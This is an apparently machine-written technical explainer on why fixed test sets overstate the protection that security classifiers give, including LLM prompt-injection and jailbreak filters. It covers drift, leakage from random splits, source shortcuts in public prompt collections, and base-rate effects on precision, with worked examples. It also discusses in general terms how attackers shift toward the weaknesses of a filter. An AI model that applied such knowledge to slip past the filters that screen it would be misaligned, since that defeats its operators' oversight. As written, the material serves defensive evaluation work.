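# Evaluating security classifiers on changing data streams: why fixed test sets can overstate protection

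## What a test-set score estimates and what deployment requires

A security classifier is a program that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless ones. Antivirus products use them to recognise malware, mail services use them to catch phishing, and companies that run chatbots use them to screen prompts. Prompt filters mostly look for jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get output that the developer trained the chatbot to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the chatbot will process.

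Developers usually build security classifiers with machine learning, fitting a model to examples labelled as attack or benign. They hold back some of the labelled examples, run the finished model on them and count its mistakes. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split of the data the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. It works when future inputs resemble the held-back examples. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers typically train a model once on fixed data and deploy it expecting this resemblance to hold. In security it often doesn't, partly because attackers change their methods to evade the classifier, so a classifier with a good test score can still give poor protection.

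### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most classifiers output a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the system flags every input that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users, so any error rate applies only to a classifier at a particular threshold.

Suppose developers test a prompt filter on 10,000 labelled prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks and 9,000 are benign. At their chosen threshold, the filter flags 980 attacks and 90 benign prompts. They can compute all the usual measures from these counts.

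| Measure | Definition | Value on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also recall, or true positive rate) | share of attacks that the filter flags | 980 / 1,000 = 98% |
| Miss rate | one minus the detection rate | 2% |
| False positive rate | share of benign prompts that the filter flags | 90 / 9,000 = 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged prompts that are attacks | 980 / 1,070 = 91.6% |
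| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 94.7% |
| Accuracy | share of all prompts that the filter sorts correctly | 9,890 / 10,000 = 98.9% |

AUC, another common measure, does not require choosing a threshold. Developers lower the threshold from its highest value to its lowest, plot the detection rate against the false positive rate, and take the area under the curve. That area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. Because AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, a filter can have an excellent AUC and still perform badly at the threshold used in deployment.

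The detection rate is computed only from attacks and the false positive rate only from benign prompts, so neither depends on the mix of the two. Precision, F1 and accuracy do depend on it. The base rate, the share of inputs that are attacks, is 10% in this test set. With one attack per thousand prompts, the same filter at the same threshold would have a precision of about 9%.

### What the test set estimates

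In the theory, inputs and their correct labels come from a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), where x is the prompt and y is its true label. A loss function ℓ puts a price between 0 and 1 on each verdict. In the simplest case a wrong verdict costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. The risk of a classifier f is its expected loss:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

With the simple loss, the risk is the miss rate on attacks and the false positive rate on benign prompts. Over all traffic, it is the weighted sum π × miss rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate, where π is the base rate. Computing the risk exactly requires knowing P, so the teaching page *Estimating the risk with a test sample* presents the test error as an estimate that is valid only if the test examples played no part in training, including the tuning of settings.

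The estimate also requires the test examples to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same P. "Independent" means that knowing one example gives no information about the others. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) note in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that the usual estimates of accuracy from held-out data are accurate if future inputs are independent draws from the distribution that produced the training data. A random split of one dataset imitates this situation.

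Under these conditions a confidence interval describes how far the score may be off. For a proportion p̂ observed on n examples, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a classifier catches 980 of 1,000 test attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 96.9% to 98.7%. This interval accounts only for how much the count would vary between samples of 1,000 attacks from the same distribution. Had the developers tested 10,000 attacks and caught 9,800, the interval would shrink to between 97.7% and 98.3%. The larger test would give them a more precise detection rate for the old kind of attack, but no more information about next month's attacks.

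The interval can be too narrow even as a measure of sampling error. Suppose the 1,000 attacks came from 100 templates, with ten near-copies of each, and the filter catches either all ten copies of a template or none. The developers then have only 100 independent observations, and catching 98 of the 100 templates gives an interval from 93.0% to 99.4%.

Language model testing in general has a related ambiguity. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), which summarises the US standards institute's publication AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty intervals for the wider population are larger because they also account for the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. For a prompt filter, the wider population is nearly always the one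 of interest. But it includes only attacks similar to those in the benchmark, so the larger interval doesn't account for a method that nobody had tried when the developers collected the data.

A classifier's score can depend heavily on the distribution chosen for the test. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Beppler and colleagues on Windows malware that they had converted into greyscale images. Accuracy was about 35% on data that kept every malware family (a group of related samples), and rose to almost 90% when the researchers reduced the number of families. Every test set reflects a choice about what counts as the population, even if its builders didn't make that choice deliberately.

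### From one distribution to a stream

A deployed filter faces a stream, that is, inputs in the order in which they arrive, and the distribution behind them may change. The notation needs only a time index. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, write P_t for the distribution at time t and define the risk at that time as

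R_t(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P_t.

P_0 is the distribution before deployment, and the test set yields an estimate R̂_0 of the risk R_0 under it. The error in using that estimate at time t splits into two parts:

R_t − R̂_0 = (R_t − R_0) + (R_0 − R̂_0).

The confidence interval covers sampling error, R_0 − R̂_0. The difference R_t − R_0 is the effect of drift, meaning any change over time in the distribution of inputs, labels, or labels given inputs. A larger test set does not reduce this effect.

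Suppose the prompt filter is now deployed for twelve weeks and receives 100,000 prompts a week, 100 of which are attacks. In week 7 a new attack family appears and makes up half of all attacks from then on. The filter catches 40% of the new family until its developers retrain it at the start of week 10, and 98% afterward. Throughout the twelve weeks, it catches 98% of the old attacks and flags 1% of benign prompts, or 999 a week.

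| Weeks | Old attacks caught per week | New-family attacks caught per week | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 98 of 100 | none sent | 98% |
| 7–9 | 49 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 69% |
| 10–12 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 98% |

These are expected counts, and actual weekly counts would vary around them. The 69% is far below the test set's interval. The interval was calculated correctly, but for a distribution that no longer described the attacks by week 7.

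### What can change, and who changes it

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines drift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Researchers classify drift by which part of that distribution changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, a chatbot might gain a programming feature, and users begin pasting in long source files. In label shift, or prior probability shift, the base rate p(y) changes, but attacks and benign prompts each look the same as before. A burst of familiar attacks is one example. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same text deserves a different label. For example, a company might ban a request it used to allow.

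These categories overlap. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) warns that a change in p(y) can alter p(y|x) even when each class looks the same as before. In the prompt filter's case, suppose a phrase is nine times as common in attacks as in benign prompts. In the test set, with one attack for every nine benign prompts, a prompt containing the phrase has an even chance of being an attack. In live traffic, with one attack for every 999 benign prompts, the chance is below 1%.

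The change in week 7 is also hard to classify. The base rate stays at one in a thousand, but the content of the attacks changes, and so does p(x). If no benign user writes such prompts, their correct label has not changed, because they would have counted as attacks in week 1 if anyone had sent them. Lu and colleagues mention that some researchers call this type of change "virtual drift", because the true boundary between the classes stays where it was. The name is unfortunate for security work, because the filter learned its own boundary without any data from that region and misses 60% of the attacks that now arrive there.

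Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that it is more practical to distinguish harmful shifts, which raise the risk by more than a stated tolerance, from benign ones. They give medical diagnosis as an example that the textbook categories do not fit, because a disease's prevalence changes with the season and its symptoms may also change through mutations and partially effective treatments. Their argument applies well to prompt filters. An operator wants to know whether the filter is missing more attacks or blocking more customers, and would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every change in what people talk about.

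Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. Lu and colleagues distinguish four types: sudden drift; incremental drift, which passes through intermediate states between old and new; gradual drift, in which old and new alternate for a time; and recurring drift, in which an earlier state returns. The prompt filter faces sudden drift. Recurring drift matters in security because attackers can return to an old method once defenders have stopped training against it.

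The cause of the change matters at least as much as its form. Some change is natural, meaning it would happen even if no one had deployed a classifier. Examples include new products, languages and software, or a different set of users. Natural change can make a classifier much less effective, even when no attacker adapts to it. Ceschin and colleagues describe two malware detectors trained on data from different regions, each of which missed far more malware in the other's region than in its own.

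Attacker-driven change moves toward a filter's weaknesses, because attackers drop the attempts that the filter blocks and copy the ones that get through. P_t therefore depends on f. Two filters guarding similar services will in time face different attacks, and comparing them on one shared test set doesn't account for this.

Security data change quickly. Ceschin and colleagues cite earlier work in which 68% of the phishing emails that Gmail blocked differed from one day to the next, and other work suggesting that 30% of the Windows malware released each day may belong to unknown families. Neither figure isolates how attackers respond to a classifier, since criminals also change their wording and tools for other reasons. But turnover on that scale makes a test set outdated quickly, whatever the cause.

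### Three targets for deployment

"How well does the filter protect?" has at least three different answers once R_t can vary.

The average risk over a stream of T periods is (R_1 + … + R_T)/T. Zhang and colleagues, following Podkopaev and Ramdas, monitor the running average and raise an alarm when there is enough evidence that it exceeds R_0 by more than a tolerance. The average suits harms that add up, such as the hours analysts spend on false alarms.

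The risk in the worst period is the largest of R_1, …, R_T. It is the better target when good weeks do not undo the harm done in a few bad ones, as when an attacker needs to steal a database only once. Its value depends on the period length. Daily figures show short failures that weekly figures average out, but they are noisier.

The risk under the attacker's best choice looks beyond what has happened to what could. Let 𝒬 be the set of attack distributions that the threat model allows, the threat model being the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, sees and can spend. The target is then the largest expected loss over 𝒬:

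sup over Q in 𝒬 of E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q.

Expected loss is an average over attacks, so an attacker does best by sending only the kind that gets through most often, if the threat model allows it. The risk under that attack can be far above R_0 even without drift, because the weakness exists from the first day, even if nobody has found it.

The prompt filter scores 98% on the test set, but over the twelve weeks it detects an average of 90.75% of attacks (1,089 of 1,200), and in its worst week it detects 69%. If an attacker sent only the new family before week 10, the filter would detect 40% of those attacks. The detection rate under the attacker's best choice is at most 40%, because a search for attacks against this particular filter might find some that it detects even less often.

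The average risk can never exceed the risk in the worst period, and the worst-period risk cannot exceed the risk under the attacker's best choice as long as 𝒬 contains everything seen in the stream. A low average is therefore weak evidence that either of the other two is low. For instance, with a tolerance of 10 points on the miss rate, an alarm on the running average would go off only above 12%. The filter's running miss rate peaks at 11.7% in week 9, so the alarm would not go off during three weeks in which nearly a third of attacks got in.

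### How far the risk can move

*Failing Loudly* (2018), an empirical study of methods for detecting shift, contains both halves of the practical problem: without further assumptions a shift can degrade performance arbitrarily badly, yet in practice distributions shift constantly and often harmlessly. A limit on the damage requires some limit on the shift. The simplest measure for this purpose is the total variation distance. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes it informally as the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions can assign to the same event. In symbols,

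TV(P, Q) = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For any loss between 0 and 1, the risks of a fixed classifier f under P and under Q differ by at most this distance:

|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

The proof starts with a loss that is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The risk is then the probability that f gets the label wrong. The probability of any event differs between P and Q by at most TV(P, Q), the largest such difference over all events, so the bound holds for this loss. If the loss can also take values between 0 and 1, its expected value is the average, over all cut-offs u from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds u. Each of those probabilities differs between P and Q by at most TV(P, Q), so their average does too.

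The distributions here cover inputs and labels together, so the bound holds for every kind of drift. Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, state the bound in this joint form and credit it to Ben-David and colleagues (2010). Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, prove a version for the case where the labelling rule stays the same. Their bound is looser because it uses the l₁ distance, which is normally twice the total variation distance.

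In week 7, the new family replaces half of the prompt filter's attack distribution and leaves the other half unchanged. The total variation distance between the old and new attack distributions is therefore at most 0.5, so the detection rate can fall by at most 50 points. It falls by 29 points, from 98% to 69%, because the detection rate for half of the attacks is now 58 points lower. If the filter had missed the new family completely, the overall rate would have fallen by 49 points, close to the 50-point limit.

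The same bound is much smaller when applied to all traffic instead of attacks alone. Attacks are 0.1% of prompts, so replacing half of them changes at most 0.05% of the traffic and can raise the overall error rate by at most 0.05 percentage points. Here the overall error rate rises from 1.001% to 1.030%, while missed attacks rise from 2 a week to 31. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would see almost no change. A small change in risk can therefore be reassuring only if the risk is measured on the class that matters, in this case attacks.

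The bound has serious weaknesses as a forecasting tool. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) says that total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from finite samples. Mansour and colleagues likewise consider their l₁ version uninformative in general, because the distance can be large even when a classifier transfers well. They propose a narrower measure, the discrepancy distance, which counts only differences between distributions that can affect a comparison of two classifiers from a chosen class. For right-or-wrong verdicts, it is the largest change between the distributions in how often two such classifiers disagree. Researchers can estimate it from unlabelled samples if the class of classifiers is not too rich, but bounding the risk also requires the best classifiers for the old and new data to agree closely.

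But estimating either distance requires samples from the new distribution, and the prompt filter's operator has none before week 7. An attacker also has no reason to stop at replacing half of the attacks. If the new family replaced all of them, the total variation distance could reach 1, and the bound would then allow a fall of 100 points, so it would rule out no outcome. The actual fall would be 58 points, to 40%, but the operator could learn this only by testing the filter on the new family.

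## How random splits leak the future and the source of the data

Researchers who study the prompt filter's traffic after week 12 have examples of the new attack family, which its operator lacked before week 7. They could reproduce the operator's position by training on the early weeks and testing on the later ones, but researchers usually shuffle the prompts before splitting them. Shuffling gives the classifier information it would not have in deployment. It puts examples of later attacks in the training set. It also puts prompts from every source in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can score well by recognising where a prompt came from.

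### Later attacks in the training set

Suppose the developers wait until the end of week 12 and pool the 1,200 attacks, 300 of which belong to the new family. They train a fresh filter on a random 80% of all prompts and test it on the other 20%. About 240 of the new-family attacks end up in the training set and 60 in the test set. A filter trained on the new family catches 98% of its attacks, as in the earlier example, so the measured detection rate is 98%.

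Now suppose they train on weeks 1 to 6 and test on weeks 7 to 12. This is a time-ordered split, in which every training example predates every test example. The filter has no examples of the new family to learn from, so it detects 69% of attacks, as the deployed filter did in weeks 7 to 9. The detection rate in the shuffled test is 29 points higher because that filter trained on 240 attacks from the new family, which would not have been available when the family first appeared.

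Attacks tend to come in families, which makes this leak nearly certain. Let a family have m members, and let a random split send each example to the training set with probability q. For a member in the test set, the probability that at least one relative is in the training set is

1 − (1 − q)^(m − 1).

With q = 0.8, the formula gives 80% for a family of two and 99.8% for a family of five. It treats the assignments as independent, which is nearly exact for a large dataset. One relative may be enough to spoil the test. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) points out that a single variant of a malware family in the training data may let a classifier identify many others.

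A time-ordered split still leaves some relatives of the test samples in the training set, because old families that continue into the test period have members on both sides of the cut. This overlap should remain, since a deployed filter would also have seen those earlier members.

### Android malware in date order

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, compared shuffled and time-ordered splits on 259,230 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2018. The apps come from AndroZoo, a public collection that dates each app and includes antivirus engines' verdicts on many of them. Kan and colleagues labeled an app benign if no engine flagged it and malware if at least four did. They kept malware at about 10% of the apps overall and between 8% and 12% in each month. Estimates of malware's real share among Android apps ranged from 6% to 16.3%.

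They tested two classifiers. Drebin is a linear model that uses features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. DeepDrebin feeds the same features to a neural network. For a test to count as realistic, it had to meet three constraints:

1. Every app in the training set is older than every app in the test set.
2. Within each test period, such as a month, the benign apps and the malware come from the same stretch of time.
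3. The share of malware in the test set is close to its share in the wild.

Earlier researchers had proposed the first constraint, and *TESSERACT* added the other two. The third, on the class mix, applies only to the test set, so developers may train on whatever mix works best. This constraint matters because F1 depends on the mix. With 90% malware in both the training and test sets, Drebin's F1 under cross-validation was 0.98.

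The table gives the F1 scores with 10% malware in both the training and test sets. In 10-fold cross-validation, researchers shuffle the data, divide it into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. In the realistic setting, Kan and colleagues trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from 2015 to 2018.

| Setting | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
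| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Benign apps and malware from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All three constraints met | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Pendlebury and colleagues had found similar drops on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin's score fell from 0.91 to 0.58. The score for MaMaDroid, which models which functions in an app call which others, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

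Leakage probably explains only part of the fall from 0.85 to 0.47. Cross-validation trains on nine-tenths of five years of apps, while the realistic setting trains on one year, and a classifier with less training data usually does worse even without drift. An experiment with equally large training sets would better isolate the effect of leakage. Kan and colleagues also left the classifiers unchanged for four years, which few operators would do, and the result depends on which year they chose for training. The 0.47 is therefore a poor forecast of how a maintained product would perform. Papers on malware detection have routinely presented scores like the 0.85 as evidence that a method works, although such scores don't forecast how even an unmaintained product would perform.

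Violating the second constraint has a less predictable effect. If the malware in a dataset is older than the benign apps, a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by a system function that did not exist when the malware was written. Pendlebury and colleagues found that mismatched periods inflated the scores at realistic class ratios, to 0.77 for Drebin and 0.65 for MaMaDroid. In the extended study, Drebin scored 0.30 with mismatched periods, well below its 0.47 in the realistic setting. Kan and colleagues tried eight combinations of classifier and class mix, and the mismatch raised F1 slightly in three, lowered it in four and made no difference in one.

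A likely reason is that the cue goes out of date. Suppose the training malware is from 2014 and the training benign apps are from 2015, so that a function introduced in 2015 marks an app as benign. By 2016, malware uses the function too, and the classifier labels that malware benign. Whether the cue helps or hurts depends on which periods the researchers combined. Mismatched periods therefore make a score unreliable, but not necessarily too high.

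Drift was milder for two other file types. Kan and colleagues trained a classifier of Windows programs on three months of 2017 data from the EMBER dataset, and it averaged an F1 of about 0.80 over the following 21 months. Performance dropped in early 2018 and then levelled off. EMBER's creators had deliberately included more elusive malware in the 2018 edition, so the drop partly reflects that choice. For PDF files, a classifier trained on four weeks of 2012 data averaged an F1 of about 0.97 over the next ten weeks.

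Kan and colleagues suggest that slower change in Windows and in the PDF format may explain part of this, though they acknowledge that ten weeks may be too short for drift to show. The labelling thresholds also differ. Files needed 40 antivirus detections to count as malware in EMBER, while Android apps needed only four, and a file that 40 engines agree on is probably easier to recognise. The results show that the size of the temporal leak varies with the data, so researchers can't subtract a standard correction from a shuffled score.

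### Other routes from the test set into training

Test data can still influence the classifier when the examples are in date order. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, use the term data snooping for any training that draws on information unavailable in practice. Developers do this when they compute word statistics over the whole dataset before splitting it, or when they remove outliers using the test set's averages. Choosing the threshold that gives the best result on the test set is a closely related mistake, which developers can avoid by choosing it on a separate validation set.

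Arp and colleagues also say that examples with uncertain labels must stay in the test set. A deployed classifier has to classify such inputs too. Both *TESSERACT* studies left out apps that one to three antivirus engines had flagged, which made up about 9% of the collection in the later study. Even their realistic scores may therefore be somewhat too high.

*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes how these problems persist in work on detecting attacks from records of how programs, files and network connections interact. Some researchers set their detectors' thresholds using the full distribution of scores in the test data, which an operator would have only after the test period ended. Others split the data at random, or pick the version of the model that does best in the test period.

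Test data can also leak into a prompt filter through the large language model it is built on. The model's developer may have collected the benchmark prompts from the internet years before anyone built the filter. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) treats leakage as likely whenever a test set was public before the training cutoff of a model that learned from web-scale data. A strict date split for such a filter therefore needs test prompts from after both the language model's cutoff and the filter's own training period. In one of the paper's experiments, adding 20% of the test data to the fine-tuning data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked.

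Some leaks have little effect. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared several kinds across 2,047 benchmark datasets from many fields. Choosing among model configurations by their test performance raised AUC by 0.040 on average, while using test data to decide when to stop training raised it by only 0.008. *Impact of Data Snooping on Deep Learning Models for Locating Vulnerabilities* (2024) found almost no benefit from exposing the models that encode program code to the test data. With GPT-2, accuracy was 92.5% without the leak and 92.1% with it. A leak helps a classifier only if it supplies information that the legitimate training data lacks. A random split that ignores dates can do this by putting examples of a new attack family in the training data, so it can inflate AUC by much more than 0.008.

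### Recognising the source

A random split can also inflate a classifier's score without leaking any information from the future. Researchers often take their attacks from one source and their benign examples from another, so anything that distinguishes the two sources also predicts the label.

Arp and colleagues demonstrated this on AndroZoo. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but an app flagged by at least ten antivirus engines has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese app market. A researcher who samples without regard to origin will get mostly Google Play apps in the benign class and mostly Chinese-market apps in the malware class. Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play, then added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets to one and 1,000 from Google Play to the other.

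Drebin's detection rate was 96.4% on the first dataset and 84.6% on the second. A second classifier, which used sequences of program instructions, fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. Drebin's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because benign apps outnumbered malware ten to one. The web address of Google Play was among the five features that counted most strongly towards a benign verdict, so Drebin had partly learned which app store an app came from.

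Prompt filters are prone to the same error, because their developers often assemble training data from many public collections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses 18 such collections, with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, injections hidden in emails, and ordinary questions and business messages. Fomin's classifiers are probes, simple models that classify prompts from the internal activations of a language model as it processes them. The main probe applies logistic regression to the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the final token of the user's message.

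In his test, called leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the researcher trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once. Other researchers had long used the method to study how well models transfer between domains, and Fomin applied it to collections of prompts. He merged one very small dataset into another that used the same system prompt, which left 17 rounds of training and testing.

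The probe's AUC was 0.996 under 5-fold cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin pooled the scores from the held-out datasets. Across four language models from three families, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six of the datasets have official test sets, which show the effect of including prompts from the same collection in the training data.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy on the official test set | Accuracy with the whole dataset held out |
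|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password, all attacks | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | business emails, all benign | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% attacks | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% attacks | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. The pooled AUC on the official test sets was 0.997, no lower than the cross-validated AUC, even though these test sets had looked like an independent check. A test set from the same collection as the training data does not protect against this leak, however carefully its builders kept the two apart.

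Accuracy also varied widely between datasets that contain similar attacks. When each dataset was held out in turn, the probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, which are hidden in the output of software tools, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest of the four language models, caught none of them.

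### Why single-class datasets make the shortcut easy

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so the dataset determines the label of every prompt in these eleven. A rule could identify each prompt's dataset and score the prompt by that dataset's share of attacks. This rule cannot recognise an attack, but with the dataset sizes and attack shares that Fomin lists, it would reach an AUC of about 0.97 on the whole collection, counting ties as half. Flagging every prompt from the mostly malicious datasets would give an accuracy of about 90%. The rule would be useless on a held-out dataset, because it would have no record of that dataset's share of attacks.

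A prompt's source dataset is easy to infer from the activations, even though the probe isn't given the dataset's name. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify each prompt's source. Its accuracy was 89.1% on the raw activations, which the main probe uses, and 96.6% on activations processed by a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses them as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

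Being able to identify the source does not prove that the probe relies on it. Fomin compared the weight of each sparse feature in the full classifier with its weight after removing one dataset from training. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign when at least one of the datasets was removed, which suggests that they were shortcuts. But deleting all 14 changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Single-class datasets explain at most part of the gap, which was still 12.5 points on the five datasets with a real mixture of classes. Even in those datasets, attacks from one collection may share a style or a template that attacks elsewhere lack.

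The pooled AUC may exaggerate the problem a little. Each round produces a different classifier, and the best threshold varied widely between rounds. Pooling compares a benign prompt's score from one classifier with an attack's score from another, so the AUC can fall even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. But the variation in thresholds still matters to operators, because they must choose a threshold before they know what a new source looks like.

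The paper appeared at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, and his favourable comparison of his probe with several existing guardrails needs independent confirmation. The finding about splits seems more credible because it lowers his own classifier's score, and he has released the code to reproduce it.

### Remedies that failed

Fomin tried seven standard methods to reduce a classifier's reliance on the source of the data, and none came close to closing the gap. Fomin tested six of them on Llama-3.1-8B. Three of these six reweighted the training examples so that large datasets or common attack types would not dominate, and they lowered held-out accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Balancing the classes within each dataset changed nothing. Domain-adversarial training, which penalises the model whenever a second classifier can tell the datasets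 apart, gained 0.4 points but was unstable from run to run.

Subspace projection was the most informative failure. Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best predict which dataset an example came from. Held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas deleting 16 random directions barely changed it. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail's emails but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The seventh method, deleting 22 suspected shortcut features in the larger model Gemma-3-27B, gained 0.7 points.

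Fomin's explanation is that the signs of a source and the signs of an attack partly overlap. About 9.2% of the safety probe's weight, measured by its norm, lay in the 16 directions that identify datasets, compared with 0.4% for random directions. For example, an instruction hidden in a tool's output looks unusual both because it is an attack and because few other datasets contain tool output, so removing the signs of that format also removes some evidence of the attack. Fomin did not tune these methods exhaustively, so a better version might do more. For now, the practical remedy is to measure the gap and collect more varied data, ideally with attacks and benign prompts from the same sources.

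### How common the errors are

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over about ten years. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten kinds of error. Sampling bias, meaning data that does not represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and data snooping in 73%. Every paper had at least three kinds of error, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances.

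The reviewers agreed well with one another and gave authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. They also surveyed the authors, 49 of whom replied. Those who replied agreed with 63% of the findings on average, and all accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the errors. The sample of papers was not random, because the reviewers picked ones in which machine learning was prominent. The counts show how often an error occurred, but not how much it changed each result.

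The problem persisted after the survey circulated. Evertz and colleagues audited all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. They used a new list of nine errors, so their percentages aren't comparable with the survey's. Every paper had at least one error, and the authors had discussed only 15.7% of the errors found. Data leakage was among the five errors that affected more than a fifth of the papers. That count includes cases where leakage was likely but impossible to prove, because companies rarely disclose what data they trained the models on.

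### What each split measures

A random split is still useful for estimating how well a classifier will do on further examples from the same collection, once it has trained on labelled examples of everything in that collection. Kan and colleagues accept cross-validation for detecting overfitting and for estimating performance where there is no drift. The prompt filter's shuffled 98% is a good estimate of its detection rate from week 10 onward, after the developers have retrained it on the new family. The result also shows that the filter's features can separate the new attacks from benign prompts. A filter that failed this test would be unlikely to work in deployment.

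The shuffled score is misleading when a developer presents it as the detection rate for attacks that nobody has labelled yet. A time-ordered split gives a closer estimate of that rate. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation gives a closer estimate of the detection rate on prompts from an unfamiliar source, so neither method can replace the other.

Holding out a source can still leave later data in the training set. When Fomin held out InjecAgent, which dates from 2024, the training data included LLMail, described in 2025, so the probe may have learned from later techniques before being tested on earlier ones. The training data can also include sources similar to the one held out. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests and produce similar activations, so training on one helps the probe detect the other. When Fomin held out the whole category, detection of harmful requests fell from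 71.1% to 44.6%. For a new attack family, the training data may contain no similar source.

The held-out source may also differ in ways that an operator will never encounter. If a chatbot handles no email, it doesn't matter that its filter flags 17% of the Enron messages. Fomin acknowledges that the held-out score can be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on how the chosen datasets compare with live traffic, and that the score does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the classifier.

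Splitting the data by time does not stop a classifier from learning to use an app's source. The *TESSERACT* apps come from AndroZoo, where Arp and colleagues found malware and benign apps concentrated in different markets. If that imbalance holds from year to year, a classifier trained on apps from 2014 can still use the market as a clue in 2018, and its score on the time-ordered test will overstate how well it works for anyone who scans a single market.

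A company that trains its filter on public collections and then deploys it on its own service changes both the source and the date of the data. The test closest to deployment uses labelled traffic from that service, dated after the training data ends. It includes both changes but doesn't show which one caused a drop in performance. The test set is also small. At 100 attacks a week, four weeks of traffic contain only 400 attacks, and a new family that arrives in the last week may account for 50 of them.

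## Class mix, benign traffic and thresholds

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of attacks than live traffic, so a test score can be misleading even when the data come from the right service and the right weeks. The prompt filter catches 98% of attacks and flags 1% of benign prompts, both in the test and in its first weeks of deployment. Yet attacks make up 92% of the prompts it flags in the test and 9% of those it flags in deployment.

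### How precision depends on the base rate

Let π be the base rate, d the detection rate and a the false positive rate. Out of N prompts, πN are attacks, and the filter flags dπN of them. The other (1 − π)N prompts are benign, and the filter flags a(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the flagged attacks by all flagged prompts gives the precision, and N cancels:

precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)a].

For the prompt filter, this gives 980/1,070, or 91.6%, in the test set and 98/1,097, or 8.9%, in a week of live traffic. The number of attacks caught per false alarm is d/a × π/(1 − π). For this filter, d/a is 98 in both settings, but π/(1 − π) is 1/9 in the test set and 1/999 in live traffic.

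The table applies the same filter, at the same threshold, to four mixes. Its AUC would be the same in every row.

| Share of attacks | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| 10% (the test set) | 91.6% | 94.7% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% (live traffic) | 8.9% | 16.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.002% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 99.0% |

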